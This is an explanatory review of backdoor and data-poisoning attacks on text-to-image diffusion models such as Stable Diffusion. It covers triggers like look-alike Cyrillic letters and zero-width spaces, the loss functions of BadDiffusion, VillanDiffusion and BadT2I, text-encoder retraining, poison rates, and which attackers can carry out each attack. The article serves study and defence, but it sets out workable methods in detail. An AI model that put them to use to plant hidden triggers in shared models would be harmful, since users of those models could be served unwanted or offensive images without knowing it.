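# Backdoor attacks on image generators: how triggers, poisoned data and computing cost limit them

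## What is a backdoor in an image generator, and what is said to limit it?

A backdoor in an image generator is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has placed in the model. The model works normally until its input contains a certain sign, called the trigger, and then it produces whatever the attacker chose beforehand, called the target. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) used a single letter as the trigger. They altered one part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, and gave it a prompt for boats on a lake. The model produced boats on a lake when the prompt was spelled normally, but when a Cyrillic "o" replaced a Latin one, it produced Rick Astley, the singer whose music video is used in an old internet prank. The two letters look identical on a screen, but a computer stores them under different code numbers (U+043E and U+006F),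 so the model receives different inputs.

People rarely type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt by accident, so an attacker needs a way to insert it. Struppek and colleagues suggest a malicious version of the online tools that offer to improve people's prompts. Emojis, acronyms, names and everyday words also work as triggers. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used "cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. Unsuspecting users will type a word that common themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to alter their prompts. A backdoor can ignore the prompt and produce a different scene, as with Rick Astley, or keep the scene and change one attribute, such as the style. Struppek and colleagues used inoffensive targets in their experiments, but they warn that the same mechanism could produce pornography, violence, or pictures that discriminate against a particular group.

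### Poisoning, adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

Data poisoning is closely related to backdoors, and people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, with or without a trigger. Struppek and colleagues give the example of a classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) that always mistakes one breed of dog for a cat. An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, as Gu and colleagues did in 2017 when they trained a model to misread traffic signs marked with a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense on Deep Learning*, Bai, Xing and colleagues (2024) credit this work as the first on backdoors in machine learning.

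Anyone who has a finished model can also add a backdoor without poisoned pictures, by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The Rick Astley backdoor was made this way, with a little extra text-only training of the part that processes the prompt.

An adversarial input leaves the model unchanged. The attacker has to find an input that an unmodified model happens to handle badly, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger. Adding five random characters to the end of a prompt can be enough to change what Stable Diffusion produces, according to work reviewed by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Before look-alike letters were used as backdoor triggers, Struppek and others had found that they shifted the images of an unmodified Stable Diffusion towards cultural stereotypes. The model had picked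 up that reaction from its training data without anyone intending it, whereas the Rick Astley response was added deliberately.

A jailbreak is usually a type of adversarial input. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for prompts or input images that get past a safety checker and produce unsafe content, whereas other adversarial inputs produce wrong content. The user of a backdoored model may well be the victim of the attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

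### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture is left. It learns to do this from pictures that the training program has spoiled on purpose. Take a training image $x_0$. The program mixes random (Gaussian) noise into it over many small steps, until nothing of the image remains. An influential early version used 1,000 steps, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain. The program need not go through the steps one at a time, because a formula gives the spoiled image at any step $t$ directly:

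$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that is close to 1 at the early steps and close to 0 at the late ones. So $x_t$ is a blend, mostly picture at first and mostly noise later. A neural network, the denoising network, receives $x_t$, the step number $t$ and an encoded version of the caption, $c$, and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, captions, steps and noise:

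$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program feeds the network pure noise, subtracts part of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeats.

This loss does not measure whether a caption accurately describes its picture. If an attacker pairs a caption containing a trigger with a picture of their choice, learning that pair lowers the loss just as learning an accurate pair does.

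Stable Diffusion has three main parts: an autoencoder, a denoising network and a text encoder. The autoencoder shrinks each image to a compact array of numbers before noise is added, and turns the finished array back into an image at the end. (In the loss above, $x_t$ then stands for the compact array.) In between, the denoising network removes noise from the array. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each, which the image part can use. It comes already trained from CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned to match images with their captions. A Cyrillic "o" gives different tokens from a Latin one, which allows a backdoored model to produce Rick Astley for one prompt and boats for the other.

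The encoded prompt steers the picture through the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. Each layer multiplies the encoded prompt by two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and gets a key and a value for every token. From the half-finished picture it computes a query for every location. Then it combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

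The layer compares the query at each location with the key of each token to determine how strongly each word acts on that part of the picture. It divides the results by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, to keep the numbers in a reasonable range, and the softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The location then receives a mixture, in those shares, of the tokens' values, which determine what each word contributes. For example, a patch where a hull is forming might match the key for "boat" strongly, and so take in mostly the value for "boat".

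This matters for security because the matrices are small and easy to access in an open model. Guo and colleagues treat $W_K$ and $W_V$ as the place where the model stores its associations between words and visual content. Certain changes to them make the word "cat" produce the stripes and mane of a zebra, even though the text encoder and the rest of the model are unchanged. An attacker can instead alter the text encoder or retrain the whole denoising network. In diffusion models that take no text, the trigger can be a pattern in the starting noise.

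### Who the attacker is

How hard a backdoor attack is depends on what the attacker controls. Bai and colleagues list attack categories from an earlier survey, including data collection attacks, outsourcing attacks and attacks through pretrained models. For image generators, these three categories correspond to quite different kinds of attacker.

The web poisoner only posts altered pictures or captions on the internet and waits for someone to collect them. Developers train large image generators on huge collections of pictures and captions from open sources, which Truong and colleagues name as one of two reasons why diffusion models are vulnerable. The poisoner does not control the loss, the length of training or the filtering, and cannot be sure that his examples will end up in the collection. But he doesn't have to pay for the training, because the developer does.

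A hired trainer trains a model for someone else and controls the whole process, including the data, the loss and the noising procedure. Bai and colleagues say that BadDiffusion, which they call the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, requires changes to the training data and to the forward and backward diffusion steps. An attacker who can only post pictures on the web could not change those steps. The customer can test the delivered model, but it will appear to work normally unless the test includes the trigger.

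Another attacker, the republisher, downloads a finished model, alters it and uploads the result for others to use. Truong and colleagues give open platforms full of pretrained models as their other reason for worry. Struppek and colleagues describe a republisher who has a clean text encoder and a modest set of text prompts, and who spreads the altered encoder through a malicious code repository or a web address that resembles the real one. He needs neither the original training data nor any knowledge of the system in which the victim will use the encoder. Struppek and colleagues add that people mostly use such encoders without further training, so the backdoor need not survive any. Unlike the web poisoner, the republisher has to supply his own computing, but no one inspects his data because he never has to share it.

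How much a need for lots of data limits an attack depends on who the attacker is. The republisher can generate ten thousand poisoned pictures with a script in an afternoon, while the web poisoner may have no realistic chance of planting that many.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, as judged by a classifier. Guo and colleagues took 100 prompts containing "cat", ran each with ten different random starting points, and used an image classifier to count how many of the 1,000 images showed a zebra. Their own attack, REDEditing, scored 91.3%, compared with zero for an unaltered model.

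The classifier only detects whether an image contains a zebra, so a zebra in an absurd setting counts as a full success. Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate could not easily describe a backdoored generator's behavior. Among other measures, they checked whether the altered text encoder encodes all prompts containing the trigger in nearly the same way, regardless of their other words. If it does, the trigger has overridden the rest of the text.

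A backdoor should also leave the model's ordinary work alone, or users will notice. For this, researchers mostly use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a standard image-recognition network, take the features it computes, and compare the two clouds of features by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

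A lower FID is better. In backdoor papers, the generated images usually come from prompts without the trigger, so a rise in FID means the backdoor has damaged normal output. FID also changes with the number of images and which real images are chosen for comparison, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

It pays to look at the numbers themselves. Guo and colleagues write that the FID of their backdoored model differs from that of the clean one by less than 1.3%. Their results table has 25.34 for the backdoored model and 19.47 for the clean one, a rise of about 30%. The ratio is 1.30, so this is probably a slip in the prose, but it turns visible damage into almost none. (Their attack still does better on this measure than the four older ones in the same table, whose FIDs run from 30.11 to 46.52.)

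The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text. CLIP encodes both, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings, often multiplied by 100. What a high score means depends on the text. Guo and colleagues compare pictures made with the trigger against a prompt that openly asks for the target, so a high score means that the attack worked. Their backdoored model scored 29.62 and the clean one 7.72. They also compare ordinary pictures with ordinary prompts, where a high score means that the model still works normally. The backdoored model scored 27.01 on this test, down from 30.89 for the clean one.

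When an attack aims at one exact picture, researchers can use the mean squared error between the output and the target image, which is the average of the squared differences between their pixels. A value near zero means that the model has reproduced the picture almost perfectly. The measure is useless for the zebra example, since a flawless zebra in a different pose would score badly. It is also different from the squared error in the training loss, which compares the noise the model predicts with the noise that was added.

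These numbers don't measure whether a defender could find the backdoor. When Guo and colleagues call an attack stealthy, they mean that the model produces good ordinary images when the trigger is absent. That hides the backdoor from a casual user, but not necessarily from a program that checks incoming prompts for signs of a trigger.

### Where the three limits come from

In the introduction to their paper, Guo and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are "inherently limited" by three things: "meticulously toxic data, substantial computational costs, and rigid trigger responses". The first means that an attacker must carefully prepare harmful training examples, and the second that training takes machines and time.

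The meaning of "rigid trigger responses" is less clear. It could mean that the target appears whether or not it suits the rest of the prompt. Guo and colleagues spend much of their paper on this problem. In their example, the prompt is "a man feeds a cat", and an earlier attack swaps in a zebra without adapting the scene around it, so the picture looks wrong. The phrase could also mean that a fixed trigger with a fixed response is a regularity that a defender can search for. The second meaning matters more for security, because detection may end the attack, while a picture that looks wrong is only a nuisance to the attacker.

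The sentence also leads up to a new attack that works by model editing, which means calculating new values for chosen weights directly instead of training them. This avoids most of the data and computing. People who introduce a new attack have some reason to describe the old ones as laborious. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues likewise described training an encoder from scratch on poisoned data as slow and expensive, and offered a method that takes less than two minutes per backdoor and works with any collection of English text.

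Three years later, Guo and colleagues listed that method among those that need "time-consuming model fine-tuning and large amounts of backdoor data", but their own results table reports that it took 1.07 minutes. Of the four older attacks in the table, only one, which took about twelve hours, fits the phrase "substantial computational costs". The other three took between five seconds and two and a half minutes.

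Guo and colleagues cite two works for the claim, and neither tests it on image generators. One is a survey by Bai and colleagues, which covers 102 attacks and 85 defences across deep learning. Only a few of its sentences concern image generators. They mention the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues (in a passage on language models), briefly describe BadDiffusion, and mention one detection method. The survey's long table of results is collected from other papers, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs.

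The survey describes ways around each limit. One attack on language models needs no task data and changes the encoding of a single word, another involves no training, and several use triggers that vary from one input to the next. These attacks target language models and classifiers, so they don't prove anything about image generators, but they make "inherently" seem too strong a word for these limits.

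The other work, the survey by Zhang and colleagues, is an odd choice because it covers adversarial prompts against finished text-to-image diffusion models and does not discuss backdoors. It also reports no experiments of its own. Its most relevant remark, about defences, is that retraining all of a model's weights to remove an unwanted concept takes a lot of computing, while calculating new weights directly is much quicker. This point about computing weakens the claim as much as it supports it, since an attacker can do the same calculation.

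The claimed limits could still be real, even if they are badly supported. Twelve hours is a real burden, and many published attacks do tie one fixed trigger to one fixed response. But a single good counterexample would disprove the claim that attacks are inherently limited like this, while barely weakening the claim that most attacks so far have worked this way. Only experiments on image generators can settle which claim holds. They need to establish how much poisoned data an attack needs, and whether the attacker in question can get it into the model; how much computing the attack takes, and who pays for it; and whether a backdoor has to join a fixed trigger to a fixed response, and if so, whether that is enough to make it detectable.

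## How does training on poisoned data plant a backdoor?

To plant a backdoor through training, an attacker has to teach one model both its ordinary work and the response to the trigger. This is fairly easy with a classifier, because the attacker can stamp the trigger on some of the training pictures, give them a false label, and train as usual. But an image generator has no label to falsify, and the simplest generators take only random numbers as input. The attacker therefore has to find a place for the trigger and a way to make training connect it with the target.

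### Backdoors in older generators

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) attacked two older kinds of image model, autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). An autoencoder, like the one inside Stable Diffusion, learns to shrink pictures and rebuild them, and its loss measures how far each rebuilt picture is from the original. For some training batches, Salem and colleagues stamped a coloured square on the input and measured the distance to a target picture instead. After that, any picture with the square came out as the target. In one version, the target was a negative of the input picture, and on photos of celebrities the autoencoder produced it about as accurately as it rebuilt clean pictures (a mean squared error of 0.0036 against 0.0031).

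A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator tries to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the list by setting its last number to −100. The other numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so such a value practically never occurs by chance. The researchers also added a second discriminator, which compared pictures from triggered lists with real examples of the target, and trained the generator against both. One of their generators made small photos of animals and vehicles from ordinary lists and handwritten digits from triggered ones. Its FID on the ordinary photos was only 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's.

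In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) tried simply adding target pictures to the training set. This worked badly because nothing in such a set connects the target with the trigger. If one training picture in ten shows a devil's face, a GAN that has learned its training set well should produce a devil's face about one time in ten, not specifically when it receives the trigger. Rawat and colleagues needed at least 10% target pictures to get reasonable copies of the target, and at that level the attack was easy to notice and training was unstable.

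What worked much better was to write both of the attacker's aims into the loss. In one version, Rawat and colleagues started from a finished generator $G$ and trained an altered copy $G^*$ to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert G^*(z) - G(z)\rVert^2\,\right] + \lambda\,\lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

The left-hand term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary inputs $z$. The right-hand term pulls the copy's output for the trigger towards the target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker needs no training pictures, because the original generator supplies the correct outputs for ordinary inputs. On a GAN for small photos, the FID barely changed (51.52, against 51.43 for the clean model), and the altered generator reproduced the target almost perfectly.

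### BadDiffusion: a path from the trigger to the target

This loss doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models. A GAN turns its input into a picture in one pass, so the attacker can compare the output with the target and correct the generator. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) points out that a diffusion model's training objective doesn't explicitly contain the model's inputs and outputs. In training, the network makes one noise prediction at a time and never runs through the many steps needed to produce a finished picture. A trigger placed in the starting noise has to steer the process through all of those steps.

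Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, found a way to do this, which they named BadDiffusion. They changed the way in which the training program spoils the pictures. In ordinary training a picture fades into pure noise. In BadDiffusion the target fades into noise with the trigger in it:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

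Here $y$ is the target and $r$ is a picture containing the trigger. The noise $\epsilon$ is as strong as in ordinary training. Only the middle term is new, and it grows as the target fades.

For example, a pixel might have the value 1 in the target and −1 in the trigger. Early in the process, when $\bar\alpha$ is 0.81, its square root is 0.9, so the pixel's average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. When $\bar\alpha$ has dropped to 0.25, the target and trigger have equal weight and cancel out. At the end, only the trigger contributes to the average. The table compares this with a pixel of value 1 in ordinary training.

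| $\bar\alpha$ | Average in ordinary training | Average in BadDiffusion | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The network learns to reverse the steps in both columns, gradually turning noise centred on 0 into an ordinary picture and noise centred on −1 into the target.

This example holds only for pixels that the trigger covers. Chou and colleagues define $r$ as a clean training picture with the trigger stamped on it, so outside the trigger the target fades into an ordinary photo. This definition suits the repair of damaged photos, another use of diffusion models, because the trigger would then sit on a real picture. It seems odd only if the attacker adds the trigger to pure noise. BadDiffusion worked for both uses.

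The loss has to change as well. For clean training pictures, Chou and colleagues keep the ordinary loss. For poisoned ones, the network has to predict the noise plus a share of the trigger picture:

$$L_{\text{poisoned}} = \left\lVert\, \epsilon + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha_t$ belongs to a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. The fraction follows from how the sampler, the program that runs the network repeatedly to make a picture, uses the network's prediction. The sampler multiplies the prediction by $(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ before subtracting it. Most of the fraction then cancels, so the sampler subtracts $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, which is exactly the amount of trigger that the altered noising process adds in one step.

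Ignoring the noise, a noising step where $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is 0.99 multiplies the pixel by 0.99 and adds 0.01 times the trigger. If the pixel's value is 1 and the trigger's is −1, the result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. To reverse the step, the sampler subtracts 0.01 × (−1), which gives 0.99, and divides by 0.99, which gives 1 again. The network's prediction contains this correction, so the victim can use the standard sampler, and the attacker only has to get the trigger into the starting noise.

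The network can distinguish the two paths because a trigger covers many pixels. A single pixel often isn't enough, since noise centred on 0 and noise centred on −1 overlap a lot, and a value of −0.5 could easily come from either. But a trigger that shifts a square of 14 by 14 pixels by −1 moves the average over the square to −1, and with 196 pixels the random error of that average is only about 0.07, so the shift can't be mistaken for ordinary noise.

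This would also explain why smaller triggers can work worse. Chou and colleagues used a grey box as the trigger and a shoe as the target, and shrank the box from 14 by 14 to 4 by 4 pixels. The mean squared error between the output and the shoe rose from 0.10 to 0.29, not much better than the 0.34 of a model with no backdoor. But when the trigger was a stop sign, size made no consistent difference, so the number of pixels can't be the only factor.

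With the larger box and a poison rate of 10%, the error fell to 0.006, and the model produced a nearly perfect shoe. Chou and colleagues also backdoored a model that makes faces, so that it produced a cat when they added an image of glasses to its starting noise.

The ordinary pictures didn't get worse. With the shoe as target, the FID (lower is better) improved from 14.83 for the original model to 8.41. The extra training may have caused this rather than the backdoor, but the paper's check is confusing. It reports an FID of about 28.59 for a model that had the same training on clean data, and describes this as better than the original, although the number is higher.

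### More targets and more samplers

The target in BadDiffusion is one fixed picture. Chen and colleagues trained models to produce three kinds of target: pictures from a class already in the model's training data (such as horses), pictures from a class outside it (handwritten eights), or one particular image (Mickey Mouse). They used two triggers, a faint Hello Kitty blended into all of the starting noise and a white square in the corner of the noise.

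With Hello Kitty as the trigger, a model for small photos produced horses 90.1% of the time when horses were the target, and eights 99.3% of the time when eights were. When the target was an image of Mickey Mouse, the model copied it almost exactly. With the white square as the trigger, the rate for horses dropped to 79.3%. Without a backdoor, the model's FID was 4.60. With one, its FID averaged over the two triggers was 4.61 for Mickey Mouse, 4.72 for horses and 4.80 for eights. Chen and colleagues suggest that a whole class of pictures takes up more of the model's capacity than a single image, which seems plausible, though these differences in FID are small.

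The white square had to contain a little noise for the backdoor to work well. When the square was perfectly white, the share of convincing eights fell from about 75% to 40%, and a grey patch kept appearing in the corner of the pictures. A diffusion model gets its variety from the randomness of the starting noise. The pure white square had no randomness, so the model could not produce varied pixels there.

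Unlike BadDiffusion, TrojDiff trains its network to predict only the noise and uses a special sampler to remove the trigger. This keeps the loss simple, but the backdoor works only with that sampler, and an attacker who has merely published a model can't count on others using it.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) extended the same researchers' earlier attack, BadDiffusion, to other samplers. The original sampler adds a little random noise after every step. Many people prefer faster samplers that add none. With these, the same starting noise always produces the same picture, and BadDiffusion hardly works. In one test with a stop sign as the trigger, Chou and colleagues had measured an error of 0.128 with a fast sampler, compared with 0.009 with the original one and 0.148 for a clean model.

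A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step has to remove more noise to compensate, so it gives the network's prediction twice the weight that a deterministic sampler does. Both weights are correct for the noise, but neither sampler adds any fresh trigger. A correction that removes the whole trigger in a sampler that adds noise therefore removes only half of it in a deterministic one, and the process never reaches the target. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues multiply the trigger part of the loss by $2/(1+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is 1 for samplers that add noise and 0 for those that don't. This doubles the correction for deterministic samplers to make up for their lower weight. The attacker chooses $\zeta$ before training, so presumably he has to guess which kind of sampler his victims will use.

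With this change the attack worked on seven fast samplers, on latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed picture as Stable Diffusion does, and on score-based models, which cover the picture with stronger and stronger noise without fading it. While working on BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues had found by accident that it mostly fails if the sampler clips its estimate of the picture to the normal range of pixel values at every step. This defence was weaker against the changed attack. With most of the fast samplers, the backdoor survived clipping, which instead made the ordinary pictures worse.

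### Moving the trigger into the prompt

Most people who use Stable Diffusion type a prompt and never change the starting noise. A trigger in the text is therefore far more useful to an attacker who wants to reach them, and it is also easier to plant.

VillanDiffusion includes such an attack. Chou and colleagues left the text encoder unchanged and trained the image part of Stable Diffusion on ordinary pictures with their captions and on the target picture paired with captions that also contained a trigger word. They didn't need a new noising process, because the network receives the trigger word with the rest of the caption at every step. They also used the ordinary loss for the poisoned pairs, with no correction.

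How well this works depends on the trigger word. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked on both captioned faces and captioned Pokémon. The word "anonymous" worked on the faces but badly on the Pokémon, because there the text encoder encoded captions almost identically with and without the word. The image part therefore received nearly the same input either way, and the target appeared about as often without the trigger as with it.

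A month earlier, in May 2023, Zhai, Pu and colleagues had published BadT2I, a more ambitious attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. Its trigger is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen but that the text encoder still registers. They trained three kinds of backdoor. The pixel backdoor puts a small fixed image in the upper left corner of the picture, the object backdoor turns one thing into another, such as a dog into a cat, and the style backdoor changes the picture's style, for example to a black and white photo.

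For the pixel backdoor, Zhai and colleagues pasted the patch onto training pictures, added the trigger to the captions and used the ordinary loss. On its own this would gradually damage the model's normal output, so they added a regularising loss. They kept a frozen copy of the clean model, whose weights never change, and penalised the model in training for departing from it on captions without the trigger:

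$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen copy's prediction. Rawat and colleagues had used the same idea on GANs. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and the backdoor loss.

For the other two backdoors the frozen copy has another job as well. It becomes a teacher. To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues take a picture of a cat with the caption "A cat sits in an umbrella", for example. The teacher gets a noisy version of the picture with its true caption. The model in training gets the same noisy picture, but its caption contains the trigger and has "dog" in place of "cat". It then has to match the teacher's prediction:

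$$L_{\text{object}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{dog + trigger}}) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t, c_{\text{cat}})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The model learns to treat "dog" plus the trigger the way the clean model treats "cat". The regularising loss uses pictures of dogs with normal captions, so that "dog" without the trigger still produces a dog. Zhai and colleagues used a teacher because they had only a few hundred pictures for each swap. A model trained directly on those pictures might memorise them, whereas the teacher has already learned what cats look like in general.

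The style backdoor works the same way, except that the teacher's caption ends with an added style, such as "black and white photo". For both the object and style backdoors, Zhai and colleagues changed only the captions and the loss, not the pictures.

Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether each attack had worked. The FID of the clean model was 12.97.

| Backdoor | Target | Success rate | Change in FID |
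|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Landscape image | 97.8% | +0.03 |
| Pixel | Smiling face drawn in lines | 88.5% | +0.33 |
| Pixel | Letter M | 98.8% | +0.47 |
| Object | Dog to cat | 65.8% | −0.22 |
| Object | Motorbike to bike | 73.0% | −0.02 |
| Style | Black and white photo | 75.7% | +0.19 |
| Style | Watercolour painting | 60.1% | +0.28 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | +0.16 |

The backdoors did almost no measurable damage to ordinary pictures. Their success rates are a little less certain than they look, because imperfect classifiers measured them. The classifiers for patches and styles were right more than 95% of the time in tests, but Zhai and colleagues claim only "over 90%" for the object classifier, so a difference of a few points in the object-swap success rates doesn't mean much.

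With the trigger in front, the word "puppy" produced a kitten, although the training captions for the swap had used only "dog" and "cat", so the model had learned more than to replace one word with another. Zhai and colleagues also planted a patch, an object and a style backdoor in a single model, each with a different nonsense word as its trigger. The success rates stayed about the same (98.1% for the patch, 61.8% for the object and 72.9% for the style), and the FID rose to 13.49.

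The pixel backdoor still took hold without the regularising loss, when poisoned pairs were simply mixed into the training data. But the FID was always worse than with the loss and, more surprisingly, so was the model's copy of the patch.

The regularising loss can also make a trigger more precise. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger in plain poisoning, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They then put fragments of the phrase, and the whole phrase in the wrong position, into the captions of the regularising loss, which trains the model to produce ordinary pictures for those captions. After that, the patch appeared only when the prompt began with the complete phrase.

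### Why the model learns pixels faster than meanings

The pixel backdoor was fully effective after about a quarter of the training steps that the object and style backdoors needed, and it ended up more reliable. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings, but they don't explain why.

The most likely reason is that every poisoned picture has a patch with the same pixels in the same place, so each one pushes the weights in roughly the same direction. The model can learn one fixed response to the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt. By contrast, turning a dog into a cat takes a different change each time, depending on the dog's position, size and orientation.

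Learning to produce the patch also lowers the loss much more than learning that the caption should mean "cat". When the picture is almost entirely noise, a network that has learned the patch can predict every pixel in that corner, so its error there drops sharply. A network that has learned the caption's new meaning can predict something about what the picture will contain, but not where the ears will go. Its error drops only a little, so the network learns less from each example. At the later, less noisy stages, the cat is already visible in the training picture, and the caption hardly matters.

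Cross-attention maps, which show where the picture responds to the trigger, fit this explanation. For the pixel backdoor, the response was concentrated on the patch. For the dog that became a cat, it was concentrated on features that distinguish the two animals, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. For the style backdoor, it spread over the whole picture. Complexity doesn't seem to be what slows the learning down, since the detailed landscape had a higher success rate than the simple smiling face. TrojDiff's results also point this way, though only slightly, since the single image of Mickey Mouse disturbed the model less than a whole class of horses or digits did.

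These results aren't cleanly comparable, though, because none of the experiments varied only the type of target. The pixel backdoor learned from actual noise and the other two from a teacher model, and a different classifier judged each kind of backdoor.

### What the attacker has to control

Zhai and colleagues' attack requires more than the "data poisoning" in their paper's title. They assume that the attacker controls the training process. He has to keep a frozen copy of the model running next to the one he is training, and replace the loss with his own. Like BadDiffusion, the attack suits a hired trainer, or a republisher willing to do some training, but not someone who can only put poisoned data on the web.

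In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) listed five attacks on diffusion models, the four in this section and the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues, and marked all five as changing the training objective as well as the data. They also marked BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion as changing the sampling process, which is harder to justify because both use standard samplers. Perhaps they counted the trigger in the starting noise as a change to sampling.

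Pan and colleagues then tested what poisoned data can do alone. They stamped a small pattern on pictures of various objects, captioned them all "A photo of a garbage truck", and trained Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. When they asked the model for a garbage truck, 54% of the results showed something else with the pattern on it. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, though no real garbage truck in the training set had carried it, and 26.1% were normal. Pictures for other prompts were as good as a clean model's, with an FID of 22.88 against 22.91.

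This attack does real damage without any control over the training, but the backdoor is crude. An ordinary request for a garbage truck triggers it, so anyone who wants a picture of one will soon notice that something is wrong.

In their VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues go further than Pan and colleagues and write that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models". This is right for triggers in the starting noise. A training set contains pictures and captions, but the noise comes from the training program, so nobody can add a trigger to it by posting a picture.

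An attacker can plant a backdoor triggered by the prompt without controlling the loss, if enough of his poisoned examples reach the training set. VillanDiffusion's caption attack uses the ordinary loss on altered pairs of pictures and captions, which amounts to plain data poisoning at a very high poison rate. Zhai and colleagues also got their pixel backdoor to work by poisoning alone. Controlling the loss does give the attacker a more precise trigger and a model that behaves more normally without it.

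## How can a backdoor be planted without poisoned images?

An attacker can leave the training pictures alone and tamper with the meaning of words, by changing either the vectors that the text encoder computes or the way the cross-attention layers use them. An attacker can also use personalisation, a method for teaching a model a new object from a few photos. This requires pictures, but they can be ordinary ones given the wrong name.

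### Retraining the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues made a Cyrillic "o" trigger images of Rick Astley by retraining Stable Diffusion's text encoder until prompts containing that letter had nearly the same encoding as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The rest of the model was unchanged and turned this encoding into a picture as usual.

The training uses a frozen copy of the clean encoder, $E$, and a second copy, $\tilde E$, whose weights change. There are two losses:

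$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(E(y),\ \tilde E(v_{\text{trigger}})\big)\right] \qquad L_{\text{utility}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(E(w),\ \tilde E(w)\big)\right]$$

Here $d$ measures how much two encodings differ, $y$ is the target prompt, $v_{\text{trigger}}$ is an ordinary prompt with the trigger inserted, and $w$ is an ordinary prompt without it. Training minimises $L_{\text{utility}} + \beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backdoor loss. To change a single attribute, the attacker makes each target from the prompt itself, replacing the word that contains the trigger with, for example, "black and white photo". The frozen copy encodes this target, so the backdoored model keeps the rest of the scene.

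The losses compete because they act on the same weights, and a triggered prompt may differ from an ordinary one by a single letter. Pushing all prompts towards the target would lower the backdoor loss but raise the utility loss. Struppek and colleagues measured the conflict by varying $\beta$. In the table, a similarity of 1 means two encodings point in exactly the same direction. The clean encoder's FID was 17.05.

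| Weight of the backdoor loss ($\beta$) | Similarity to the target, with trigger | Similarity to the clean encoding, without trigger | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 17.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 |
| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 |

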